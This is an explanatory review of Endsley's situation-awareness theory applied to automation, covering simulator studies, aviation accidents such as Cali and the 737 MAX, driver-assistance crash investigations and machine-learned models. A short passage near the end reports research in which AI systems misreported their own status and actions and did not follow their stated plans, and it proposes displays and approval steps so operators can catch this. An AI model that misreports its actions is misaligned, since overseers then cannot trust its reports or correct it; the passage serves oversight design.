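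The evidence that control increased trust comes mainly from where pilots looked, since their ratings of the automation did not differ significantly between handoff methods. Pilots spent about 13% of their looking time on the automated fuel task with voluntary handoffs and about 26% with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret less monitoring as more trust, but pilots who have chosen when to hand over a task may have less need to check what has changed. Looking less also does not show that trust was better calibrated, because the automation was far from perfect and, in Endsley's model, looking at it less is one way that operators lose awareness.

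The US Air Force's list of factors that affect trust does not include control over handoffs. If further studies confirm that it affects trust, it should be added. The finding is still consistent with the Air Force's design rule that operators should normally decide when to switch automation on.

This setting also made it hard to show the value of transparency. The pilots already had four tasks to watch, and the panel added another thing to monitor. Because handoffs were forced, they could not use the panel's information to accept or refuse a change. The tasks only loosely resembled flying, so the pilots could draw on little of their experience. And 24 people in short sessions are too few to settle how the two factors interact.

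### Does the trade-off occur in complex work?

Researchers who work with professional crews also dispute the suggestion, from Onnasch's meta-analysis of mostly student experiments, that more automation makes people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this "lumberjack effect" with data from a 2002 Halden experiment. Eight crews used four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close.

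Crews did not handle the failure significantly worse with more automation, and their situation awareness, as measured by a questionnaire, improved. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties, as the lumberjack model predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this less weight because it did not appear in the crews' performance. They concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

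Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal issue. Their paper, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, makes five objections:

- The valve failed, not the procedure system. Automation that goes on working properly may well help a crew deal with a fault elsewhere.
- The awareness questionnaire asked how important various plant readings were, not what they were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
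- The operators' reports of difficulty deserved more weight, since they bore most directly on the question.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The valve objection works better as a defence of the lumberjack model than of Endsley's theory. Endsley asks whether operators notice and handle anything the automation cannot, and a stuck valve during an automated procedure is a fair example.

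The objection about sample size is serious for both. In a simple paired comparison of two conditions, eight crews give only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in the paired scores. The difference would have to exceed one standard deviation for the chance to reach 80%. The difficulty ratings seem to have come from individual operators, and there were about three times as many operators as crews. This could explain why the ratings showed an effect and the performance scores did not.

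The awareness result is also weak evidence against the theory. It was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and knowing which readings matter is closer to having a good mental model than to knowing the plant's current state.

Jamieson and Skraaning offer other evidence from an experiment in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient without significantly affecting awareness, workload or the handling of failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, and the reported statistics are consistent with only six participants. Jamieson and Skraaning also list four earlier studies with professional or military participants. In one, with air traffic controllers, the degree of automation had no consistent relationship with any of six outcomes. Jamieson and Skraaning's table appears to use Onnasch's scoring, under which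 a small study can easily score zero even when an effect exists.

Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for moments when crews fell out of the loop in a 2009 experiment, in which an agent started up a reactor. They used awareness and performance scores, recordings, interviews and the judgments of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to lose track. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew stayed in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 slides, which report that crews working with what seems to be the same agent were worse at detecting problems.

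Another objection is that the degree of automation may not be measurable in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to score six scenarios from a 1998 experiment by how often and for how long various automatic devices were active, minus the operators' manual work. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios by changing the formula. This makes it risky to predict how an entire plant's crew will perform from a "level of automation". The problem is smaller when designers compare versions of one system that differ only in which steps the computer carries out.

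Jamieson and Skraaning say that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting performance during twenty years of realistic simulator studies. This is a good reason for designers not to apply laboratory results mechanically. But Endsley's conundrum is a claim about likelihood, so a few small studies that don't find the effect cannot refute it. Studies with enough trained crews can limit how large the effect could be in such crews, if they report the range of effects consistent with their data. Defenders of the conundrum also need to say how large an effect they expect, since otherwise no result from professional crews could count against it.

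### Testing the theory or the display

Critics of transparency accept more of Endsley's theory than these disputes suggest. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) agree in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that operators can rely on automation appropriately only if its behaviour is understandable and predictable. The disagreement is over how to achieve this and what else trust depends on. Skraaning and colleagues point out that trust has many sources unrelated to how much a system discloses. They also consider letting fail-safe automation run unseen to free operators' attention. On Endsley's theory, this would be acceptable only where operators never have to step in, and designers can be wrong about that.

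A display's failure therefore does not necessarily mean that the theory behind it is wrong. Skraaning and colleagues found that researchers who used Chen's transparency model assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different interfaces, and sometimes within one interface. Eight of the 17 experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* used that model, so problems in applying it affect a large share of the evidence.

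Pilots rated their understanding no higher with Vogl and colleagues' panel than without it, so the panel may not have made the system more transparent in Endsley's sense, at least in the pilots' own judgment. The start-up agent is harder for the theory to explain. Operators thought its displays helped them predict, and their trust rose, but they were worse at detecting problems than without the agent. Still, people can feel able to predict a system and be wrong.

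To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter could freeze the simulation, ask crews what the agent will do next and which coming situations it cannot handle, and compare their answers with what it actually does. The experimenter would then have the agent make some mistakes and count how often crews accepted its correct actions and stopped its wrong ones. If a display did not improve crews' predictions, the display would be at fault. If crews predicted the agent much better but became no better at choosing when to rely on it, this would be evidence against the theory, provided they had the time and authority to intervene. All crews would need the same degree of control over the agent, because otherwise the experimenter could not separate the effect of control from the effect of the information.

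Research on ships meets some of the requirements for such a test. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. A task like this can show whether professionals understand a display when asked to study it. Testing whether that understanding protects a ship would also require a long watch in which navigators have other work to do and the system makes a mistake without warning.

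## Accident reports, and drivers' accounts of automated cars

Accident reports describe experienced crews in real danger who had no reason to expect a failure, conditions that simulator studies can rarely reproduce. But investigators work backwards from a bad outcome, often without being able to ask the people involved what they were thinking. Drivers of automated cars can describe how the automation affects their attention, but they cannot easily report what they failed to notice.

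### Reviews of aviation accidents

*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) lists 26 accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013 in which automation played a part. In one, near Miami in 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was focused on an apparent landing-gear fault. A light push on the controls disengaged the altitude hold, and the crew did not hear the warning before the plane crashed. In another, near San Francisco in 1985, an engine lost power and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limits. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a steep dive before the crew regained control.

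Endsley sorted Gawron's cases by the kind of problem the operators had, and some cases had more than one. She attributed 58% to low awareness in crews who were out of the loop, 27% to confusion about what the automation was doing, and 36% to difficulty directing it. In 38% of the cases, someone had selected the wrong mode or switched the system off by accident. In a crash near Strasbourg in 1992, for example, the crew apparently set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. A crew approaching San Diego in 1990 made almost the same mistake but caught it in time.

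These percentages come from a collection of examples rather than a representative sample. Twenty-four of the 26 cases date from before 1997. One case was a flight operated by Airbus, the manufacturer, and the entry for a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago mentions only the pilot's delay in using reverse thrust.

The list also has no comparison group. Suppose crews lose track of the automation on 5% of all flights, and those flights account for 58% of accidents. An accident is then about 26 times as likely on such a flight as on any other:

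(0.58 / 0.42) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 26.

If crews lose track on 40% of flights, it is only about twice as likely. Accident reports cannot show which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody investigates the flights that land safely.

Other reviews collected complaints and expert opinion as well as accidents. Funk and colleagues (1999), in *Flight deck automation issues*, compiled evidence on 92 issues. Gawron reproduces an earlier table by Funk, Lyall and Riley showing how often their sources cited each problem. Automation that hides its state accounted for 6% of citations, automation that does not behave as pilots expect for 5%, and pilots' inadequate understanding for 4%. These three problems, the closest to Endsley's theory, together make up 15%. Pilots' excessive confidence in automation accounted for 7%, and too little confidence for 3%. These counts show how often people raised a problem,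 which may differ from how often it causes accidents.

A 1996 international review led by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that pilots "too frequently had limited understanding" of what their automation could do and how it behaved, according to the aviation journalist David Learmount. Pilots also disagreed widely about which modes to use, and about whether to switch the automation off in unusual situations.

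Some analyses give automation a smaller role. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) used US accident records from 1983 to 1999 and found that mechanical problems contributed significantly to the accident total, while automation problems did not. The regression seems to have had only 16 data points, probably one for each year, so it could easily have missed a real effect. *Identifying the paths of activated failures of human-automation interaction* concludes that crew resource management, meaning how well a crew communicates and shares its work, is the most important target for prevention. Errors of skill were 12.7 times as likely where it was poor. This is compatible with Endsley's account, since a crew that communicates badly will also share less of what its members know, but it suggests that a better display is only one remedy.

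### Cali, 1995

On December 20, 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 was descending at night through a long mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia. The Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Buga, and only four of the 163 people on board survived. In its *Cali Accident Report* (1996), Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found no fault in the aircraft. Endsley and the accident investigator Barry Strauch later used the crash as a case study in automation and situation awareness.

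The flight had left Miami about two hours late, and the captain wanted to make up time. The crew had prepared to land on runway 01, which meant flying past the airport and turning back. When the controller offered a straight-in approach to runway 19, they accepted after a four-second discussion. They then had to find the new chart, reprogram the flight computer and descend faster, all at the same time. Cali had no radar, so the controller knew the aircraft's position only from what the captain told him.

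The table shows the crew's awareness at each step from there, with approximate local times. It includes the captain's route change a minute before the offer.

| Time | What the crew could see | What they understood | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:35 p.m.: the captain enters a direct course to the Cali beacon | A route from which the computer had dropped every waypoint before Cali, including Tulua | Neither seems to have noticed that Tulua was gone | To report passing Tulua, as the controller had asked |
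| 9:37: one of them enters "R" for the Rozo beacon near the runway | A list of 12 beacons, nearest first, then a line leading off the map to the east-northeast | They took the first "R" for Rozo, but it was Romeo, in Bogotá | A course towards the runway |
| 9:38: the aircraft is flying east | Their heading and descent, but no terrain on the map | The first officer asked where they were, and the captain did not know | They could not say where they were heading |
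| 9:40: the captain searches for Tulua | No Tulua, because the map did not normally show beacons behind the aircraft | He probably thought he was using the computer wrongly | That further attempts would find it |
| 9:41: they turn back towards the runway's centreline | Darkness ahead, then a ground-proximity warning | They knew they were off course | No mountain, until the warning sounded |

The crew applied full power and raised the nose, but did not notice that the speedbrakes were still extended. The recording ended 13 seconds after the warning began. If the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second into the manoeuvre, the aircraft could have been 150 feet higher at the point of impact and might have cleared the ridge.

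At Cali, the computer did what its designers had programmed it to do. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that an interface has to convey the automation's behaviour even when the automation "performs as designed" and the result is unsafe. The chart labelled the Rozo beacon "R", but the computer's database had given that letter to the Romeo beacon and would find Rozo only under its full name. The same company supplied the chart and the database, and the two beacons shared a radio frequency and a Morse identifier. Nobody had told the crew that they had to enter Rozo's full name, so they had no good reason to predict that "R" would turn them towards Bogotá.

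Their training had also given them a misleading mental model of the flight computer. According to Aeronautica Civil, airlines taught pilots that it either worked or failed completely. Since it was plainly working, the captain would have blamed his difficulties on his own typing and kept trying. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, he trusted a system that was usually reliable and expected any serious fault to be obvious.

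Better transparency might have prevented the accident. Boeing had already developed a change that kept the intermediate waypoints on the display, but this aircraft did not have it. Still, the map showed the line towards Bogotá, and American Airlines required pilots to check a course change and get the other pilot's agreement before making it. The crew skipped that step because they were in a hurry. The airline had also given well over 95% of its pilots a training session about a similar crash near Kathmandu, in which the crew kept working at the flight computer until they hit a mountain. Aeronautica Civil concluded that telling crews about the danger is not enough, because pilots who have lost awareness cannot be expected to know that they have lost it.

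Gawron's entry for Cali differs from the official account. It attributes the turn to the autopilot heading back to Tulua and does not mention Romeo. Gawron's version is mainly about a late entry, while the official one is mainly about a computer whose naming rules the crew did not know. Anyone who classifies accidents from such short summaries, as Endsley did with Gawron's list, may assign some of them the wrong cause.

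### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The official account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The crew were fighting an automatic function they could not predict, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. According to a paper that Mumaw co-wrote, Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX feel and pitch like the previous model of 737.

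KNKT found that MCAS relied on a single faulty sensor and that Boeing had not told pilots about the function. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and its false readings indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall.

The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the crew saw messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the nose kept dropping. But the crew got no alert that the two angle sensors disagreed, because that alert did not work on their aircraft, and nothing on the display identified MCAS. A wheel beside each pilot's knee turned as the tail moved, but on a 737 it also turns in normal flight, when a different function makes small adjustments.

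MCAS was also hard to predict from experience. It stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switch on the control column, so each correction seemed to work, but it started again about five seconds later if the false reading continued. The captain made more than 20 corrections before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small to keep the nose up.

Two other flights help to show how much difference understanding made.

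| Flight | What the crew knew about MCAS | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the evening before, same aircraft | Nothing | Switched off the electric trim and adjusted the tail by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | Nothing | Countered each movement with the trim switch | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Boeing had issued a warning after the first crash | Switched off the electric trim, could not turn the wheel by hand at high speed, and switched it back on | Crashed, killing 157 people |

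The previous evening's crew had a third pilot in the cockpit. They did not understand the cause either, and reported that the familiar trim function was running in the wrong direction. But they recognised that the tail was moving when it should not, a problem that a standard procedure covers whatever the cause. They then left important details out of their defect report, and nobody corrected the fault before the next flight. Knowing what a machine is doing protects people only if they can still act on that knowledge. The Ethiopian crew had more information about MCAS but still crashed, because the usual way of taking over did not work at the speed they were flying.

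Endsley's theory explains the Lion Air accident well as a failure of understanding and prediction, but her account of trust adds little to that explanation. The pilots could not trust MCAS too much or too little because they did not know it existed. They were also not out of the loop in the usual sense, since they were flying by hand.

Boeing changed MCAS to act only if both sensors agreed, to act only once in response to a false reading, and never to push harder than a pilot could pull. These changes reduce how much a pilot has to understand in an emergency, in keeping with the US Air Force's design rules. Boeing also revised its manuals and training. This disclosure was overdue, but the software changes protect even a crew that has forgotten the manual. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarises the investigators' nine contributing factors, which went beyond the design and included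 a badly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete defect report, and the crew's difficulty in managing many alerts at once.

Pilots' mental models can also have gaps about functions that the manufacturer has disclosed. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation had behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86%, and fell as the automation became more complex. It was unrelated to flight experience or to experience with automation. If this holds generally, designers cannot rely on pilots to learn the logic of a complex system by flying it.

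### Whether lost awareness explains an accident

Aeronautica Civil quoted Endsley's definition of situation awareness and named the crew's lack of it as one of four probable causes. Some researchers think such a finding explains nothing. John Flach, in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), warned of circular reasoning, in which investigators infer from the crew's mistake that they had lost awareness, then use the lost awareness to explain the mistake. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), argued more broadly that terms such as "complacency" and "situation awareness" replace one label with another without describing a mechanism, and that nobody can disprove explanations that use them.

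Hindsight makes this worse, because after a crash investigators know which facts mattered and can always find one that the crew missed, even though it was one among hundreds at the time. Dekker has also objected that the phrase "loss of situation awareness" shifts blame to the crew, as if they had been careless with something they had.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that awareness is distinct from performance. Researchers can also compare what operators believe with what is true, so a claim about awareness can be refuted. The diagnosis matters in practice because a crew that did not know its position needs a different remedy from one that knew it but lacked the skill to recover.

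In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley wrote that people in her model also start from goals and expectations and look for information that fits them. She rejected the reading that they passively take in data, level by level. Her account describes the Cali captain better than a simple failure to perceive, because he was searching hard for a beacon he wrongly believed was ahead.

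Measuring awareness independently avoids the circularity Flach described. Researchers can use SAGAT, for example, to test operators before anything has gone wrong. If operators who answer badly later handle failures badly, their poor awareness can help to explain their poor handling. The results can also contradict this prediction, as they partly did in Endsley and Kaber's box-clearing experiment, where students with relatively good comprehension recovered slowly. The concept can therefore be proved wrong, at least where researchers measure awareness directly.

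However, simulator measurements do not show what a particular crew was thinking, so investigators need evidence from before the accident. More than two minutes before the Cali crash, the cockpit recorder captured the first officer asking where they were. The captain also asked the controller for instructions to fly to Tulua after he had passed it. Investigators could therefore conclude that the crew had lost track of their position without inferring it from the crash. Without a recording or similar evidence, the critics would be right that "lost awareness" only restates that the crew did something wrong.

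Even a well-supported finding that the crew lost situation awareness is only part of the explanation. It is much less useful than "the display removed Tulua and the crew did not notice", which points to a software change that Aeronautica Civil recommended. Its list of contributing factors, which includes the dropped waypoints and the conflicting names, is therefore a better guide to prevention than its finding on awareness. Endsley's three levels can prompt investigators to ask what information was missing, misread or misleading about the future, but they do not answer those questions.

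### What drivers of automated cars report

Drivers who must supervise a car that steers and brakes itself are in the position of an airline crew, but with far less training. In 2017 Endsley published *Autonomous Driving Systems*, a diary of six months with her own Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot kept the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead.

Endsley found problems with training, forming a mental model, confusion between modes, and functions that affected one another unexpectedly. She was also more easily distracted. Her awareness became more variable rather than simply falling, since a driver with less to do can look around more or stop paying attention. Instead of steering continuously, she gave the car separate commands and had more decisions to make about when to let it act.

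One driver's diary can show that these problems occur, but not how often. Endsley also developed the theory that predicts them, so she may have noticed them more readily than other drivers would. But few people are better prepared to supervise automation, so her difficulties are more significant than most drivers' would be.

Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of Standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers. Of these, 46% thought Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported complacency and 21% over-reliance. Some drivers let their minds wander or fell asleep, and some hung weights on the steering wheel so the car would register a hand. The drivers had volunteered, and many were early users of an unfinished product, so the percentages may not hold for Tesla owners in general.

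The same drivers described FSD Beta, which also worked on city streets, very differently. It made mistakes often enough that they had to watch it constantly, which they found stressful. As Endsley's automation conundrum predicts, they paid more attention to the less reliable system. The comparison is loose, because city streets demand more attention than motorways whatever the car is doing, and it does not show that the less reliable system was safer.

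### What self-reports can prove

The 46% of drivers who felt more aware may have been right, but their ratings are poor evidence that Autopilot improves awareness. In *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), Endsley combined 37 studies that had both rated and tested people's awareness, and found that the ratings barely correlated with the test results.

Reports of complacency deserve more weight because they often concern behaviour that drivers can observe in themselves, such as picking up a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, and because complacency is embarrassing to admit. The 45% is more likely to be too low than too high, because a driver whose attention drifts without consequences may never realise it.

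Pilots' confidential reports have the same weakness. In the FAA team's 1996 analysis, which Gawron quotes, lack of awareness of the current mode was a factor in only 6% of reports, while incorrect settings, which leave a visible trace, appeared in 28%. The team suggested that the first figure might be low because "it is difficult to report what one is not aware of".

Drivers' accounts are therefore good evidence of what they did, what surprised them and how they think the system works. But researchers need tests, eye tracking or crash data to find out how much drivers missed.

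### Investigations of driver-assistance crashes

One crash shows that a driver can predict a failure and still not respond in time. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the damaged crash cushion of a concrete barrier at about 70 mph, killing the driver. He had told family and a friend that the car had veered at that spot before. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone and that he relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention. Knowing the system's limits could help him only while he was watching the road. Similarly, a slide presentation published by the National Academies places "the Tesla Crash" at level 1 of Endsley's model because people stop monitoring and so do not notice the failure.

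The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found the same pattern in many other crashes. When it closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it had identified 467 relevant crashes, 13 of them fatal. In 59 crashes, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most of the drivers whose crashes it analysed braked or steered too late, or not at all. NHTSA concluded that there was a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

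These findings come from vehicle data rather than drivers' memories, and they are good evidence that drivers were not ready to take over. They do not show that Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents, which would require a comparison with similar cars driven without it on similar roads. They also do not distinguish drivers who misunderstood the system from those who understood it and looked away anyway.

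Two crashes into stationary vehicles in 2024 killed three people and are part of an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain motorways. In January 2025, NHTSA moved to a more detailed stage of the investigation and reported that Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approached at 62 mph or more, to avoid braking for false detections. Drivers would find this limit hard to guess, because someone who has watched the car slow behind moving traffic hundreds of times will probably expect it to stop for a parked car as well. Experience with the system makes this mistake more likely, unless the display or the training makes the limit clear.

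In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million vehicles, after 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights or entering the wrong lane. Some drivers complained that the car gave no warning of what it was about to do. The agency was examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to intervene. An attentive driver may see the red light and the car's speed but not know that the car is going to drive through until it is too late to stop.

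## Applying the theory to machine-learned models

The pilots in the 737 MAX and Cali accidents did not know the rules their computers were following, but engineers could have looked them up. A learned model may have no such rules. Its developers choose the training data and method, but training sets the numbers that determine what the model does, so nobody writes an instruction to treat, for example, a dark shape in fog as a post.

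### What changes when behaviour is learned

In *Providing understanding of the behavior of feedforward neural networks*, Huang and Endsley (1997) described a method for turning a trained neural network into rules that people could read. A neural network stores what it has learned as the strengths of connections between simple units, which mean little to a user. Earlier methods of extracting rules could handle only networks with yes-or-no inputs, but this one also handled continuous inputs, such as speed or distance. It produced fuzzy rules, whose categories apply to a degree. In the rule "if the enemy is close, turn away", for example, an aircraft at a certain distance might count as 70% close. Huang and Endsley tested the method on pilots' decisions in combat and found it effective.

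Extracted rules only approximate the network. If they match the network's output in 97% of cases, an operator who learns them will usually predict the output correctly, but the other 3% may include the unusual cases where someone has to intervene. The US Air Force warned in 2015 that such rules may not capture everything a learned system can do.

The Air Force named understandability, validation and standardization as problems for learning systems. Validation means showing that a system is safe enough to use. A learned system has too many possible states for anyone to test them all, and it is hard to find where its competence ends. Standardization becomes a problem when systems keep learning in use. Two identical aircraft might learn different lessons, so a pilot who could predict one would be wrong about the other. Freezing the system after training would keep the aircraft alike but leave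 them unable to adapt. The Air Force still saw a large benefit in learning, because designers no longer have to foresee every combination of conditions, which the designers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot failed to do.

Even a frozen model's behaviour can change. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that the "same" AI system may act differently after a change to its standing instructions or the tools it can use, or because it has stored memories of earlier work. Developers also replace models with new versions. Any of these changes can make a user's correct mental model wrong. For example, suppose a radiologist has learned that a model misses small tumours near the ribs, and an update fixes this but makes the model worse at reading images from an older scanner. The radiologist may keep double-checking the ribs and trust the model's readings of the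 older scanner's images too much, even if the new version is more accurate overall.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Learned models also inherit the problems of older automation. As Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. The operators end up watching the system and taking over when it fails.

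Automation erodes the abilities operators need to take over. Manual skills fade without practice, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it. Later operators of an automated plant lack the years of manual work that the first operators can draw on. Operators who take over suddenly also lack a detailed picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get this picture.

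Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody must then notice if the alarm fails.

Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in asking operators to check a computer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot follow its calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if their judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to overrule the computer's. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". If operators must monitor the details, she wrote, the computer has to use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

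Few learned models meet that condition. The task is still sometimes possible, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An engineer can test a program they could not have written, but a pilot often has no quick way to check a diagnosis in flight.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and advised against "graceful degradation", in which performance declines gradually, because it makes failures harder to notice. The US Air Force, by contrast, wanted learned systems to degrade gracefully. A system could do both by giving an early warning and then continuing to work as well as it can. A chatbot that gives wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones neither fails obviously nor degrades gracefully.

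### Endsley's ironies of artificial intelligence

Forty years after Bainbridge, Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, proposed five more:

- AI is "still not that intelligent".
- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people can understand it.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to identify its limits and biases and know when to use it.
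- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how trustworthy it is.

Endsley's claim about the intelligence of machine-learned models is out of date. She argued that ChatGPT could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words, that machine learning coped badly with new situations, and that it lacked the model of cause and effect needed to predict events. Her weakest step was to infer what models could do from how developers had trained them. Her definition of an intelligent system included the ability to solve novel problems, and by late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day.

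The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society was still using the claim earlier that year. In *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), it cited Endsley's paper and said that AI was not intelligent or reliable enough for complex settings where lives are at stake. It urged the US Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation and other critical fields unless developers met conditions on transparency and testing. The case for such conditions is stronger if it rests on reliability alone. Endsley's main conclusion was that people would still have to oversee AI. This conclusion requires only that AI sometimes makes serious mistakes and that people can catch enough of them. It would weaken if models became so good that most of the decisions their overseers overruled were correct.

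Endsley's argument about understanding starts from mental models. Users cannot look up a learned system's rules, so they have to build a mental model from experience, and it goes out of date when the system changes. She cites Druce and colleagues (2021), who found that people tend to form highly inaccurate mental models of AI systems and resist correcting them. However, she treats intelligence and adaptiveness together, although they may have different effects. Frequent changes make any system harder to follow, while greater ability can make it easier to predict, because the operator can expect the right answer. The irony she describes still holds, but it grows stronger with more frequent updates rather than with greater intelligence.

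People often compensate for an unreliable system by watching it more closely when it is likely to struggle. To do so, they have to realise when their own awareness is low, and Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis found that people judge this badly. She adds that more capable AI will reduce awareness further, as her automation conundrum predicts. Her evidence does not show that people also judge their own awareness worse when the AI is better, but they probably do. Operators often discover that they missed a warning sign only when something goes wrong, which happens less often with a better model.

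Endsley argues that training data can be unrepresentative without the developers realising it, and that users know even less about the data. She counts any use of a system outside the conditions of its training as a kind of bias. People also tend to start from the system's recommendation and look for information that confirms it. But a bias hidden inside a model may still show in its results. Endsley's examples, from hiring and facial recognition, are well known because people did detect them. If a hiring model rejects 50% of one group and 40% of another, equally qualified group, a recruiter who sees 20 applicants from each could easily attribute the gap to chance, but an auditor who sees 1,000 from each could not. The irony therefore applies mainly to individual operators. Better models may strengthen it, because they make errors less often and people use them for a wider range of tasks.

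Endsley argues that people judge information partly by its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. A chatbot can hide all of this by blending good and bad sources into one smooth answer. Endsley cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. The test did not measure whether readers believed them, and it is a poor guide to later models. A sentence can include a source, a date and a doubt, so natural language itself does not cause the problem. Where designers leave these out, the problem gets worse as models improve, because wrong answers become as polished as right ones.

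### What a display would need from a learned model

For AI systems, as for other automation, Endsley prefers real-time displays to explanations when tasks are fast, because explaining every action would soon overload the operator. A display can also show what the system can do now, including any changes since the operator was trained.

Many methods of explaining learned models have helped developers more than users. A heatmap, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the model's answer, but users still have to compare many heatmaps and work out how the model would treat a new image.

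A display of the model's confidence or plans is only as accurate as the information it receives. The displays in Mercado and colleagues' experiment were always accurate, but developers of learned models cannot assume that theirs will be.

As in the fog example, a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right in each kind of situation, not just on average.

The display should also warn of inputs that differ from the training data, because the model's confidence may be unreliable for them. Endsley wants AI systems to recognise situations beyond their abilities and ask people for help. False alarms are a serious obstacle. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of these but also 5% of the familiar ones, then in 10,000 inputs it will give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, and miss 10 unfamiliar inputs. Operators who find that about 85% of the warnings are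 false may stop checking them.

Operators also need to see the system's plans early enough to intervene. A conventional autopilot's display can take the plan from the program that will carry it out. A language model can write out a plan, but it may not follow it. HFES cites 2026 research by Shapira and colleagues in which AI systems misreported their own status and actions. Designers could reduce this risk by displaying the commands the system has issued next to its stated plan, and by requiring approval for any step outside the plan.

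None of this helps an operator who is looking elsewhere. Endsley therefore also wants people to keep meaningful parts of the work and to have time to rebuild their awareness before they take control.

### Explaining what, why and what next

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply Endsley's three levels of awareness to explanations. Take a model that assesses loan applications:

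- Level 1 covers what the model did and what information it used, such as refusing a loan after taking in the applicant's income and debts.
- Level 2 covers why, such as that the debts were too high for the income.
- Level 3 covers what the model will do next or would do in other circumstances, such as approving the loan if the debts were €3,000 lower.

Sanneman and Shah point out that knowing why a system made one decision does not always let people predict others. A loan applicant who knows only that their debts were too high cannot tell how much to repay. Level 3 therefore includes the changes that would produce a different result. Chen and colleagues' transparency model does not cover these changes.

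Designers using the framework first list the decisions a person has to make and then work out what information each one requires, so they don't need to explain the whole model. Sanneman and Shah propose testing explanations the way SAGAT tests awareness, by stopping a task and asking the person what the system did, why, and what it will do. Predictions are often easy to mark because the experimenter can change the input and run the model, but answers about why are harder to mark if nobody knows the true reason.

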